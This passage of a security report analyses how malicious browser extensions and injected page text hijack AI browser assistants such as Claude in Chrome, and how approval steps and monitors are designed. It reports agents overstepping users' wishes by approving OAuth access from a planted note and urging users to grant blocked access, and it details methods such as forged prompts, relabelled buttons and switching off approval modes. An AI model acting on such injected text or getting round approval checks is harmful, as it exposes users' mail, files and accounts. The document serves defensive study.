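An extension can run a script inside a web page as though the script were part of the page. When such a script on claude.ai sends a message, Chrome correctly reports that the message came from claude.ai. Claude's extension checked this origin and accepted the message, but could not distinguish Anthropic's code from another extension's script. The attacker's prompt was sent in the same demonstration message that Koi had used.

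LayerX's test extension declared no special permissions and contained little more than a script for claude.ai. The researchers used it to make Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository and send an email. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

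Claude had some defences. It asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX forged the user's answers. It also consistently refused to share files from a company's Google Drive with outsiders. The researchers got around this by rewording the page so that the button for sharing a file seemed harmless. Claude relied on the page's labels to tell what a button did, and an extension that can edit the page can rewrite them.

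LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that someone else had already reported it, and that an upcoming version would remove the part of the extension that handled the message. When Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on May 6, LayerX found that the handler was still there. Anthropic had instead added an approval step in the side panel before Claude could open, read or act on pages.

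The new step helped because another extension can't click buttons in Claude's panel, but LayerX found two ways around it. Claude in Chrome has an "Act without asking" mode, in which it doesn't wait for the user's consent. A malicious extension could detect this mode and send commands as before. It could also start a separate panel session that behaved as though the mode were on, even when the user had chosen to approve each action.

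The patch therefore did not fully protect even users who chose to approve each action, because another program could still start a session without the promised approval check. Anthropic had fixed the symptom, commands that ran without approval, but had not changed the extension's rule for deciding which sources to trust.

LayerX's findings about the patch date from May, so they are weak evidence about the extension's current security. BragJack's result for Claude in Chrome also began with code on a trusted page, but it does not show whether the same message channel was still open in September. A reviewer should test the version now in use, in each of its approval modes.

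### What an origin can prove

These two flaws may seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who had recommended that an assistant's background component check the origin of each prompt. That check would have stopped the forged prompts in their study, but Claude's extension also checked the origin, and it failed.

Fewer parties can run code at the side panel's origin than at a public website's. The panel's files come with the assistant's own extension, and Chrome does not let other extensions inject scripts into it. A public website may run code from its owner's suppliers, from an attacker who finds a cross-site scripting flaw, or from extensions the user has installed.

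| Where the message comes from | What the browser can confirm | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| a panel page packaged with the assistant | the assistant's own address | the developer, if the page loads no outside code |
| another extension | that extension's identifier | its developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account |
| the vendor's main website | the website's origin | the vendor, another extension, or an attacker who has found a scripting flaw |
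| any of the vendor's subdomains | the subdomain's origin | all of these, and suppliers whose code runs there |

The browser's information is accurate in every row, but how much a developer can conclude from it varies. In the last two rows, the origin shows which site the code ran in, but not who wrote the code or whether the user wanted anything.

LayerX proposes that the website and the extension authenticate each other, for instance with signed requests. This would stop someone who only knows the format of the messages. It would probably do less against another extension, since a script that extension runs in the page may be able to read the page's secret or make the page sign a request. Signed requests are more useful if the user confirms each one somewhere that scripts on the page can't reach.

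LayerX also proposes a stricter rule, under which the assistant's extension would accept messages only from particular extensions, never from websites. This would have stopped both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed. However, claude.ai could no longer send the extension a task directly, so a user who began a task on the website would have to repeat it in the panel.

Sending the task through the vendor's server would not solve the problem either. The server can confirm that the message came from the user's logged-in session, but an extension that controls the page uses the same session. Weizman argues that such a session "is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command".

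### How much harm the assistant adds

Except for ShadowPrompt, all these attacks need a malicious extension already running in the user's browser. Unit 42 acknowledges that many security specialists find such attacks less interesting for that reason. An extension with wide permissions can do serious damage without an assistant. Weizman writes that it can read sensitive pages, steal information and act in the user's accounts, which he calls "already a serious compromise".

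Cubbins (2026) reported in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* that extensions for Chrome and Edge had disabled security controls to add malicious code and steal saved logins. These attacks didn't require an AI model, so a person worried about them would gain more by removing unneeded extensions than by turning off the assistant.

The same evidence shows that the attacker's first step isn't very difficult. Microsoft removed 119 malicious Edge extensions that people had downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021 (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images*). That averages about 22,000 downloads each, though some people may have downloaded several or soon removed them. Careful users can also end up with a malicious extension. Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and then send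 a harmful update to everyone who had installed them.

How much an extension gains from an assistant depends on what it could already do. The clearest gain is access to things outside web pages. Chrome's Gemini panel gave an extension access to the camera, the microphone and local files, and Comet also gave access to files. Without the assistant, an extension would have to exploit a different flaw or request a permission that would make many users suspicious. Weizman has since described an attack, ThisBash, in which an extension used Claude to run a program on the user's computer.

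An assistant can also make a small permission more powerful. LayerX's test extension ran only on claude.ai, but it could use Claude to reach Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. A store reviewer would see a small program that ran on a single website. LayerX thinks the extension would probably pass review, which is plausible, but LayerX did not report submitting it.

A browser agent may be useful to a malicious extension even if the extension can already access every website. To steal from ten services without an agent, an attacker would normally have to study ten websites and update the code whenever one changed. With an agent, the attacker can describe the goal in a sentence and leave the agent to find the right buttons. The theft may also be harder to notice, because browser agents normally open many sites and the user may think the activity is part of a task.

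For that last kind of extension, the added harm is mainly that the attack is easier and better disguised. This may partly explain why the Edge flaw, where the researchers controlled the agent but did not reach any files, scored 4.2 while the Chrome flaw scored 8.8. The low score seems fair if the extension could already read the user's mail, but it would be too low if the extension could change only the assistant's own page and used the agent to reach the mail.

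The companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in them. Unit 42's parent company sells a browser that it says prevents extension attacks, and Koi sells a service that monitors extensions. The flaws were real, since Google and Microsoft issued patches and Anthropic confirmed both Claude reports. Claims about how dangerous the flaws would be in practice have less support, because the known cases are demonstrations.

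### Design checks

A developer who controls the browser can build this separation into the browser itself. Other extensions should not be able to run scripts in the panel's frame or change its network traffic, even if they are allowed to do both to the same web application in a tab. Testers should load the application in both places with an ordinary ad-blocking extension installed, since Chrome's mistake involved a feature that such extensions routinely use. This separation will also block some useful extensions. For example, a company that uses an extension to stop employees from pasting customer records into websites would need another way to stop them from pasting those records into the panel.

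The panel should also have fewer privileges, so that an attacker who takes it over gains less. Chrome could ask the user before the Gemini application first uses the camera, as it does for a website. Most people would have to click only once, and silent recording would be much harder. The browser, not the panel, must show this prompt, because an attacker who controls the panel could otherwise answer it. Similarly, the panel could receive only the files that the user selects in the browser's own window.

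Developers who build their assistant as an extension can't stop other extensions from changing the company's website, so they should treat messages from that website as suggestions. A message could open the panel and put a prompt in the input box. The user would read the prompt and press a button in the panel. This adds a step for someone who has just typed the same request on the website. The extra step would be reasonable for tasks that use private accounts, and developers could skip it for a question that the model can answer without any tools.

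The list of permitted senders should contain exact addresses. Before adding one, developers need to find out whose code runs there, including old versions that are still online. Koi found in ShadowPrompt that the assistant was only as secure as the least secure address on its list, so suppliers' code belongs on a separate domain that the assistant doesn't trust. Moving it may take some work, since a supplier's service may expect to share the company's domain.

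A sender should never be able to choose its own level of permission. In version 1.0.70 of Claude in Chrome, another program could start a session that skipped the user's approval. The background component should read the approval mode from a setting that only the user can change in the panel, and apply it to every session, however it began. In "Act without asking" mode, the user doesn't approve each action, so the extension could refuse all prompts from websites. Users would then be unable to start unattended tasks from the website.

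Developers should remove messages that the product no longer needs. Both Claude attacks used a message that Anthropic had created for a demonstration, and Anthropic promised in its first reply to LayerX to delete the message's handler. Deleting it would have broken little except the demonstration, but it would have left the rest of the channel open, so developers still have to check what every remaining message can make the assistant do.

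These checks protect the assistant's commands, but an extension may still change the pages that the assistant reads. LayerX's altered sharing button would deceive an assistant even if the user had written every prompt. For important actions, the assistant could get the facts directly from the service, for instance by querying Google Drive for who will be able to open a file, and show them to the user before continuing. This works only for services that offer such a connection. On other websites the assistant has to rely on the page, so a company with sensitive data may have to limit which extensions its employees can install.

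## Checking that an approval came from the user

Several of the safeguards described so far ask the user for approval. SOPGuard asks before private text moves from one site to another, and Anthropic responded to ClaudeBleed by adding an approval step to Claude's side panel. These requests give no protection if another program can approve them or switch the assistant to a mode that doesn't require approval.

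### What an assistant can treat as consent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer their landlord, and the assistant displays a draft with a "Send" button. Before sending the message, the host needs evidence that a person pressed the button, because a script can simulate a click. The person must also have been able to see what they were approving, here the recipient and the full text. Only trusted code should be able to change the setting that requires approval, because an attacker could otherwise turn it off and have messages sent without asking the user.

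An approval should also apply to one particular request. In LayerX's tests for ClaudeBleed, Claude eventually accepted repeated general agreement, even when it had asked for a specific answer before a sensitive action. A host can avoid this by handling approvals outside the conversation. The "Send" button could pass the host's ordinary code an identifier for the exact draft on the screen, and the code could refuse to send anything else.

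Some buttons approve more than one action. According to Anthropic, a user who reviews each action in the current Claude side panel can allow it once, deny it, or allow everything on that website. Allowing everything saves clicking when a task has dozens of steps, but it also approves actions the user hasn't seen yet. Developers have to decide how long this approval lasts and whether it covers a task that another program starts later.

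### Real and simulated clicks

When someone clicks on a web page, the browser creates an event, a small record of what happened and where, and passes it to any script waiting for it. Scripts can create events too. Web developers simulate clicks to test their sites, for example, and some extensions do it to fill in forms. Browsers attach a flag called isTrusted to every event to tell the two kinds apart. The flag is true for a user's click and false for one that a script simulated, and the script can't change it.

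This flag is important for an assistant built as an extension because content scripts share the page's DOM, so a click simulated by the website or another extension can reach the assistant. If the assistant's script doesn't check the flag, any program that can run a script on the page can press the assistant's buttons.

Even a real click doesn't prove that the user knew what it would do, and LayerX had already shown that an extension could relabel a button on a page. The flag is also unreliable if an attacker has taken over the page's renderer, which Chromium acknowledges can then fake user gestures.

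The button's location also matters, because other extensions can click on a website but not inside Claude's side panel. In the ThisBash attack on Claude's desktop program, Weizman automated clicks on approval buttons that Anthropic had placed on claude.ai.

### A simulated click that started Claude's tasks

The security company Manifold Security reported two flaws in Claude in Chrome to Anthropic on May 21, 2026, and published them in July. The first was in the channel from claude.ai that LayerX had used for ClaudeBleed.

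In May Anthropic had stopped the website from sending arbitrary prompts to the extension and limited it to nine fixed tasks. Anthropic wrote the prompts and included them in the extension. According to The Hacker News (2026), three are practice tasks for new users, and three operate the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar. When the user clicked a button on claude.ai, the side panel opened with the chosen prompt loaded.

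Claude's extension did not check whether the click came from the user. Another extension that could run a script on claude.ai could simulate the click and choose which task would open. In Manifold's test, the browser marked the click as simulated, but Claude's extension accepted it anyway. The result was the same with three Claude models, as expected, because the mistake was in the extension's ordinary code rather than in the model.

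To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed an extension already installed in the user's browser, with access to claude.ai, and could choose only from Anthropic's nine tasks. In the default mode, the user also had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. The task ran without approval only if the user had turned on the mode then called "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

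The nine-task limit was an improvement, because ClaudeBleed had let an attacker write the whole prompt. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the limit restricted the requests without changing who could make them. Some of the fixed tasks also do more than read data. One finds promotional messages in the user's inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, and another changes sales leads in Salesforce.

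Manifold's scores look high for what it demonstrated. Neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar describes a test in which the other extension received any of the user's mail. The BragJack flaw in Edge, which had no fixed list of tasks, scored only 4.2.

The approval box may have protected users less than it seems. If the panel opened with a sensible request about Gmail, a user might assume that they had clicked something by accident or that Anthropic was suggesting a feature. Users could decide whether to let Claude do the task, but they also needed to know what had started it. A more useful warning would have been "Another program may have opened this request", but the extension could show this only if it checked where the click came from.

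### An approval mode in the panel's address

Manifold's second finding was that a parameter in the side panel's address could turn off its permission checks. The panel is a web page, and when it opened with this parameter, Claude could act immediately, without a click or a consent screen.

The parameter had a legitimate use in scheduled tasks, which Anthropic introduced in November 2025 (*Claude for Chrome Release Notes*, 2025). A task that runs at six in the morning can't wait for someone to approve each step. TechRadar reports that only this feature was supposed to open the panel with the parameter, but the panel applied the parameter no matter which code had built the address.

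An attacker could not exploit this flaw by itself. In the version Manifold tested, only Claude's extension could build that address, so a website or another extension could not directly open the panel in this state.

When the panel started this way, it displayed a red banner warning that Claude could take most actions online, but The Hacker News found that it appeared only after the session with these extra powers was already running.

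A warning at that point is not consent, because the user had no chance to refuse. Browsers handle cameras better. They ask whether a website may use the camera, then show an indicator while it is on. The indicator helps a user who has forgotten about an open call, but few people would accept it in place of the question. Claude's panel showed only an indicator, without asking first. An assistant can open an inbox and click a link in the time a person needs to read a banner, and the user can't take back an email it has sent. Scheduled tasks make the problem worse because the user may not be at the computer.

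The banner is still worth keeping. It could help a user notice and stop a long task that they didn't start.

### Anthropic's replies and the months since July

Anthropic acknowledged the reports the day after it received them and later closed both. It closed the first because its earlier report on ClaudeBleed already covered the underlying problem, and said the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix". The two flaws did have the same cause, since in each the extension trusted whatever happened on claude.ai.

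But the internal report that was supposed to lead to the fix was marked "resolved" before June 9. On July 7 Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had first tested, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News also unpacked that version, searched all 90 of its JavaScript bundles and confirmed both findings. People outside Anthropic could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that the company had accepted the remaining risk.

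A common danger with duplicate reports is that a company closes the newer one because the older one covers it, then closes the older one after a fix that doesn't stop the newer attack. Anthropic could have prevented this by rerunning Manifold's test before it marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved.

Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would make the extension reject simulated clicks. The extension would still have trusted a website that other extensions can edit, which was the larger problem. But the fix would have stopped the demonstrated attack and probably broken nothing that users relied on, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for the complete fix.

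Anthropic closed the second report as informational, meaning it accepted the description but did not consider the behavior a vulnerability. It argued that only the extension sets the parameter, and only for tasks that the user has already told Claude to run unattended.

As of July 14, The Hacker News had found no patch, no advisory from Anthropic and no CVE number for either finding. Anthropic appears not to have said since whether it fixed them. The extension has changed a great deal since July. Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105, updated on November 4, with 21 million users. In September The Hacker News reported that Forever Security could still control Claude from another extension, but the article doesn't say whether this involved simulated clicks.

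The side panel now also runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, although Anthropic says Enterprise customers keep the older panel until an account owner enables the new one. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check that compares the user's original request with actions such as submitting a form or sending a message, and blocks actions that don't match. Claude still asks before some costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases.

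That check should help against instructions hidden in a web page, but less against a simulated click, because the click supplies the "original request" and later actions would match it. The assurance that the default mode asks before each action is also out of date for the new panel, where Anthropic now lists "Automatically approve" as the default.

Users who don't know whether Anthropic fixed the flaws can still reduce their risk by choosing the mode that asks before each action and removing extensions that don't need their access to claude.ai. That mode restores the approval box but doesn't stop another extension from opening a task. Malwarebytes goes further and suggests disabling Claude's extension on computers that handle sensitive mail or business accounts until Anthropic releases a fuller fix. That advice dates from July, and a company could instead examine the current version, as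 The Hacker News did with version 1.0.80.

### When one safeguard depends on another

Anthropic and Manifold agreed about how the second flaw worked but disagreed about whether a company should fix a weakness that an attacker cannot yet reach. Manifold argued that a later bug could expose the parameter, such as a cross-site scripting flaw in the extension's options page or a mistake in the code that opens the panel. Together with a simulated click, such a bug could let another extension make Claude read the user's mail silently, even if the user had chosen to approve every action.

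Anthropic's position has a practical basis. Every large program contains internal functions that would be dangerous if a stranger could call them. A company that treated each one as a vulnerability would have less time for flaws that attackers can already use. "Informational" was therefore a fair description of what an attacker could do with the parameter in July.

Anthropic still had reason to change the parameter. An approval step is most valuable when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on everything else working. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year there is a one-in-five chance that someone finds a way to start a session in the panel, and a one-in-five chance that someone finds a way past the approval step. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 25, but it rises to one in five if whoever starts the session can also turn off approvals.

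The extension's history also makes a later bug plausible. Koi and LayerX had already found ways for outsiders to send it prompts. One of LayerX's ways around the May patch, also covered in Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*, started a panel session that skipped approvals. Nothing published shows that this method used the parameter Manifold later reported, but an outsider had recently reached the state that Anthropic said only its own code could create.

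Manifold has the stronger case, mainly because its fix requires little work. Manifold asked only that the panel ignore the parameter and always start in the mode that requires the user's approval, although Anthropic would then have needed another way to run scheduled tasks. If the fix had required Anthropic to redesign the extension, it might reasonably have waited for evidence of an attack.

### Where to store the permission setting

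A page's address is a poor place to store a permission setting because whoever opens the page can write the address. Developers can store the setting in several other places, and different programs can change each one.

| Where the setting is stored | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| the panel's address | any code that can choose the address when it opens the panel |
| the vendor's website, in the browser's storage for that site | the website's scripts and other extensions' scripts on that site |
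| the assistant's extension, in storage that content scripts can use | the extension's own code, and a compromised renderer that impersonates a content script |
| the assistant's extension, in storage closed to content scripts | the extension's own pages and background component |
| the user's account on the vendor's server | anyone who controls a logged-in session |

For an assistant built as an extension, the best place to keep the approval setting is usually storage that content scripts can't access. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a background component that already stores persistent data for Claude's extension and could enforce the setting. The panel could display the approval mode and let the user change it with a real click, while the background component checked the stored setting before every action. Altering the panel's address could then change what the panel displayed,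 but not what Claude was allowed to do.

Storing the setting on the vendor's server lets the user's choice apply on every computer. The server would need to ask the user for fresh confirmation before relaxing the setting, because an extension that controls the vendor's website can use the user's login. It could make the setting stricter without confirmation.

Scheduled tasks need an exception, but it can be narrow. When the user creates a task, the background component could store the exact prompt, the websites it may use and the user's approval. At the scheduled time, it would look up that record and run only the stored prompt, using only the approved websites. An attacker who found a way to start scheduled tasks could run one at the wrong time but could not use its permissions for anything else. The user would have to approve the task again after editing it, and a task that needed a new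 website would stop until the user returned.

A separate program can also ask for consent. *1Password in the browser 8.12.32-26* (1P_SimonH, 2026) announced a feature that lets Claude sign in to websites through the 1Password password manager. The user approves each request, and 1Password fills in the login without sharing it with Claude. 1Password should still ask for approval even if the user has turned off Claude's own approvals. But this protects only accounts that the user isn't already logged in to, and many people stay logged in to their mail for months.

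Even a well-protected setting can fail, so it helps to keep a record of who approved what. TechRadar notes that misuse of an AI tool may be hard to detect because the browser's activity and network connections look normal. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a list of approval decisions to the session files that users can export from another of its products, Claude Science. The list shows whether each action was approved, and how and when the decision was made.

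For the mail and calendar panel, a similar record could show whether the user clicked "Send", a saved approval applied, or the current mode allowed sending without asking. It should also name the component that started the task. A user who found an email they didn't remember sending could then see whether they had approved it or another program had started the task.

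## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

Developers have to choose which actions should wait for the user's approval, because people can review only so many requests carefully. A record of approvals shows whether a user clicked "Send", but not whether they understood what they were sending. Asking before every click may make an assistant slower than doing the task by hand, but without any approval step it can email the wrong person before anyone notices.

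### Five ways to ask

Most products combine several of these approval methods:

| Method | What the user decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | whether one click or entry goes ahead | many prompts, mostly about harmless steps |
| Approve a plan | the goal, the approach and sometimes the websites | the assistant writes the plan before it has read most of the pages |
| Approve a website | where the assistant may work | permission to read a site may also cover sending from it |
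| Automatic check | nothing, unless the check stops an action | the check can miss things, and the user may not know what it allowed |
| Never ask | nothing | only the model's own judgment prevents a mistake |

The automatic check is usually a second model, such as Chrome's User Alignment Critic. It doesn't get tired as a person does, but it has only the information the developers give it, so it can't determine whether the user would mind a colleague seeing a particular message.

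### The three modes of Claude in Chrome

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed two approval modes of Claude in Chrome and described a third. "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", pauses before each action. "Automatically approve" lets Claude keep working while a safety check reviews each action. The check blocks any action it classifies as unsafe, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about each step. "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", has no prompts or automatic check.

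In the classic side panel's manual mode, Claude first proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again before sensitive steps. In the newer panel's manual mode, Claude asks the user to approve individual actions instead of a plan.

Most users of the newer panel will see few prompts, because "Automatically approve" is still its default, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*.

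Anthropic also keeps two lists that are meant to apply in every mode. Claude needs the user's explicit consent to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It may not make purchases, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, download files from untrusted sources or change system files. In August the barred list also included permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash, but by November Anthropic had moved them to the list of actions that need consent. The change makes it easier to clear out an old mailbox, but a prompt is now the only listed safeguard against permanent deletion.

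These lists are hard to reconcile with "Skip all approvals". Anthropic says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and "nothing checks its actions automatically". But Claude would have to pause to get explicit consent before entering sensitive information, and something has to enforce a ban on purchases. Perhaps the model itself follows the lists, and only the separate check is off. The bans would then depend on a model that is reading untrusted pages, and an injected instruction might cause it to ignore them. Anthropic doesn't explain which component enforces the lists, so a company should not rely on them in this mode until it has tested them with accounts that contain nothing valuable.

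The documentation is also unclear about whether Claude will refuse to make purchases or ask for permission first. The permissions guide bars purchases, but Anthropic's page about the newer panel gives them as an example of something Claude asks about first, and 9to5Mac described the same behaviour in August.

### Gemini and ChatGPT

Google relies more on having the user approve a plan. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews the plan and clicks "Start Task" before Gemini begins. Gemini then aims to ask again before it sends a message, schedules an event, submits a form or changes the user's data. It may hand some steps back to the user, including final payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account.

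Some of these prompts are more dependable than others. Chrome checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, which gives the same answer every time. For purchases and messages, Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause", according to 9to5Google. Deciding whether a button sends a message usually requires judgment, and the software can get it wrong.

OpenAI separates permission to use a website from permission to do something important there. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps its own logins. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Under any of these settings, ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a payment, a booking or another action that may be hard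 to reverse.

The desktop app's built-in browser has a similar rule for messages and personal data. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT asks for approval immediately before it shares sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The request explains what ChatGPT will send, where and why. This timing lets the user judge the actual information instead of guessing in advance what a task will involve.

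The products differ most in how they treat actions with consequences outside the browser:

| | Claude in Chrome, newer panel | Gemini auto browse | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default before work begins | no plan to approve | the user approves a plan | asks before each new website |
| Paying for something | barred, according to the permissions guide | may hand the step to the user | asks for confirmation |
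| Sending an ordinary message | asks in the manual mode; otherwise the check decides, or nothing does | aims to ask | asks if the action seems hard to reverse or creates a commitment |

Neither of Anthropic's lists includes sending an ordinary message, although the company advises users to supervise Claude closely when it sends messages on their behalf. This gap matters because many of the attacks described so far ended with an email to a stranger.

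### Rescheduling one meeting

Suppose a colleague, Priya, emails the user asking to move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday at two. The user opens Claude's newer panel and asks Claude to move the meeting to the time in Priya's email and tell her. The mail and the calendar are on different websites, and Claude doesn't have standing permission for any site. The counts below come from Anthropic's descriptions of the modes, and a real agent might divide the work into more steps.

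In "Manually approve", the user would see about six prompts:

1. Claude asks to read Priya's email.
2. It asks to open the calendar.
3. It asks to change the meeting's time.
4. It asks to save the change, which also notifies the other guests.
5. It asks to write a reply.
6. It asks to send the reply.

Only the fourth and sixth prompts are for actions that affect other people, but the panel offers "Allow all for this website" at all six. A user who is tired of clicking may choose it at the first prompt and again at the second. The user then sees only two prompts, but the permission they gave for reading an email also lets Claude send one.

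In "Automatically approve", the user would probably see no prompts. The safety check would confirm that each step matched the request and let Claude continue. The user would see Claude working in the tabs, then a message saying it had moved the meeting. If Claude tried to add an unknown guest, the check should block the action, and Claude might ask the user about it.

The check may be less able to catch a wrong time. It uses the same mechanism as the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but, like Chrome's critic, not the web pages the agent has read. It therefore can't check whether a detail the user never mentioned came from a real source or was the agent's mistake. If the browser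 version has the same limit, the check could not compare Thursday at two with Priya's email.

"Skip all approvals" would also produce no prompts, and the system would not separately check for the unknown guest. The user would see the same final message as in the automatic mode, so they could hardly tell from the screen how much protection was missing.

With Gemini's auto browse, the same task should produce at least three prompts: one for the plan, one before it changes the event and one before it sends the reply. This is half as many as in Claude's manual mode, and two of the three concern actions that other people will notice.

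### How well people review prompts

People make many mistakes even when researchers tell them to be careful. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States through a website for paid research. The participants imagined training a personal assistant. They first chose which data the assistant would need for some tasks, then answered 20 questions about what it could share. For each type of data, they could always allow sharing, allow it once, refuse it once, or always refuse it.

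In five of the 20 questions, the researchers included data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much, but 97% of participants allowed unnecessary sharing at least once. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of them. About 91% of participants also refused to share something that the task required.

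Many of these errors came from not knowing what a task needs. When participants wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Reading more carefully would not have helped them much, because a prompt that names a "workspace ID" doesn't show whether a calendar tool needs one. Inattention or indifference may explain other cases, since participants who correctly recognised data as unnecessary still shared it more than a third of the time.

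Participants were more cautious when the data was obviously sensitive. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task needed them, but shared a workspace's name in 88.9% of cases where the task didn't need it. The high rate of oversharing therefore includes many choices that would do little harm. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study measured decisions about sharing data, so it doesn't show how people respond to a live request to click a button.

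Wu and colleagues propose that software learn each user's preferences and answer most requests on the user's behalf. Their model combined a person's earlier choices with those of similar people and predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, so about one prediction in seven was wrong. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for that person, and choices from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8%. Even a correct prediction only reproduces what the person would have chosen, so an assistant could share too much on behalf of someone who already does.

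The best recent figures on live prompts come from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of the tool's permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many requests, is a plausible cause. But the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful user would also approve.

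Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a programming study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This drop is stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate.

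The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point, to 89.6%.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own accounts. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they owned, and a shell command is harder to read than "Send this email to Priya". Anthropic also had a reason to publish favourable results, since it was making the automatic mode the default, which it extended to most of its apps in late October. But these problems don't easily explain the large gap between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline during a session probably also applies to browser prompts.

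The automatic check did worse when Anthropic earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, letting 17% through. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic acknowledged that the automatic mode could be worse than manual approval for someone who reviews every action carefully. The sample is small and the company has since changed the check, but this type of error also matters in browsers, where "sort out my inbox" could mean labelling messages or deleting them.

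People seem to take more interest in plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that they are willing to refuse when they understand the question and the answer affects their work. But they may reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they have found a risk, so the higher rate doesn't show that plan approval is safer.

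### When an agent answers a consent screen

Approval also matters on websites with their own consent screens. When a user connects an outside app to their calendar, the calendar service shows a page that names the app and the access it requests. Many services use a standard called OAuth for this. The service treats a click on the approval button as the account holder's decision. Attackers already trick people into approving access for hostile apps, a practice called consent phishing.

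In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead a browser agent to approve an access request on its user's behalf. The test used imitation websites and an open-source agent framework with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but an attacker had added a short note that presented an access request as part of the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note in it supplied a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends notifications about account events.

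| Test condition | Runs in which the agent completed an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Attacker's note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Harmless note instead | 0 of 92 |
| Attacker's note, with a written rule for the model | 7 of 10 |
| Attacker's note, with a check by the service | 0 of 70 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved most of the requests when given the written rule that only the user's task could authorise access. On another version of the pages, which used familiar consent wording and labelled the parties' roles, the same rule reduced approvals to one in ten. A developer who tested only that version would have thought the rule worked well. Each test had only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

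Hossen's proposed safeguard moves the decision from the model to the service that grants the access. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list of what the user's task allows, such as a named app and a named account. The service then rejects any approval that doesn't match the list. In all 70 attack runs with this safeguard, the agents followed the attacker's note, but the service rejected every approval. It accepted the approval in all 73 runs where the user had asked for that action.

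The details on the list have to be exact. In one test, the user named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, which a list naming only the app would have allowed. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and refused in all eight of its runs.

Blocking the agent from approving access did not always remove the danger. In 49 of 53 blocked attempts, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the request as a next step. A user who trusted that answer could then grant the access by hand. Hossen therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user without going through the agent's summary.

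The perfect attack rate applies only to these tests. Hossen ran the website, which required no new login before an approval, and used only one attacker's note in each scenario. On other pages, an older OpenAI model approved the request in four of ten runs. The agent framework also lacked an approval step like those in commercial browsers. Claude in Chrome is supposed to ask before it grants any authorisation, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's desktop browser asks before it changes account permissions. These rules would cover the approval in Hossen's tests if the assistant recognised it, but the page called the request an "access review", and an assistant that looked for more familiar wording might miss it.

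A real service would need to know that an agent was using the account and receive the list through a channel that web pages could not change. The test used a simple program that understood only two forms of request, so it doesn't show how well software could turn ordinary requests into lists.

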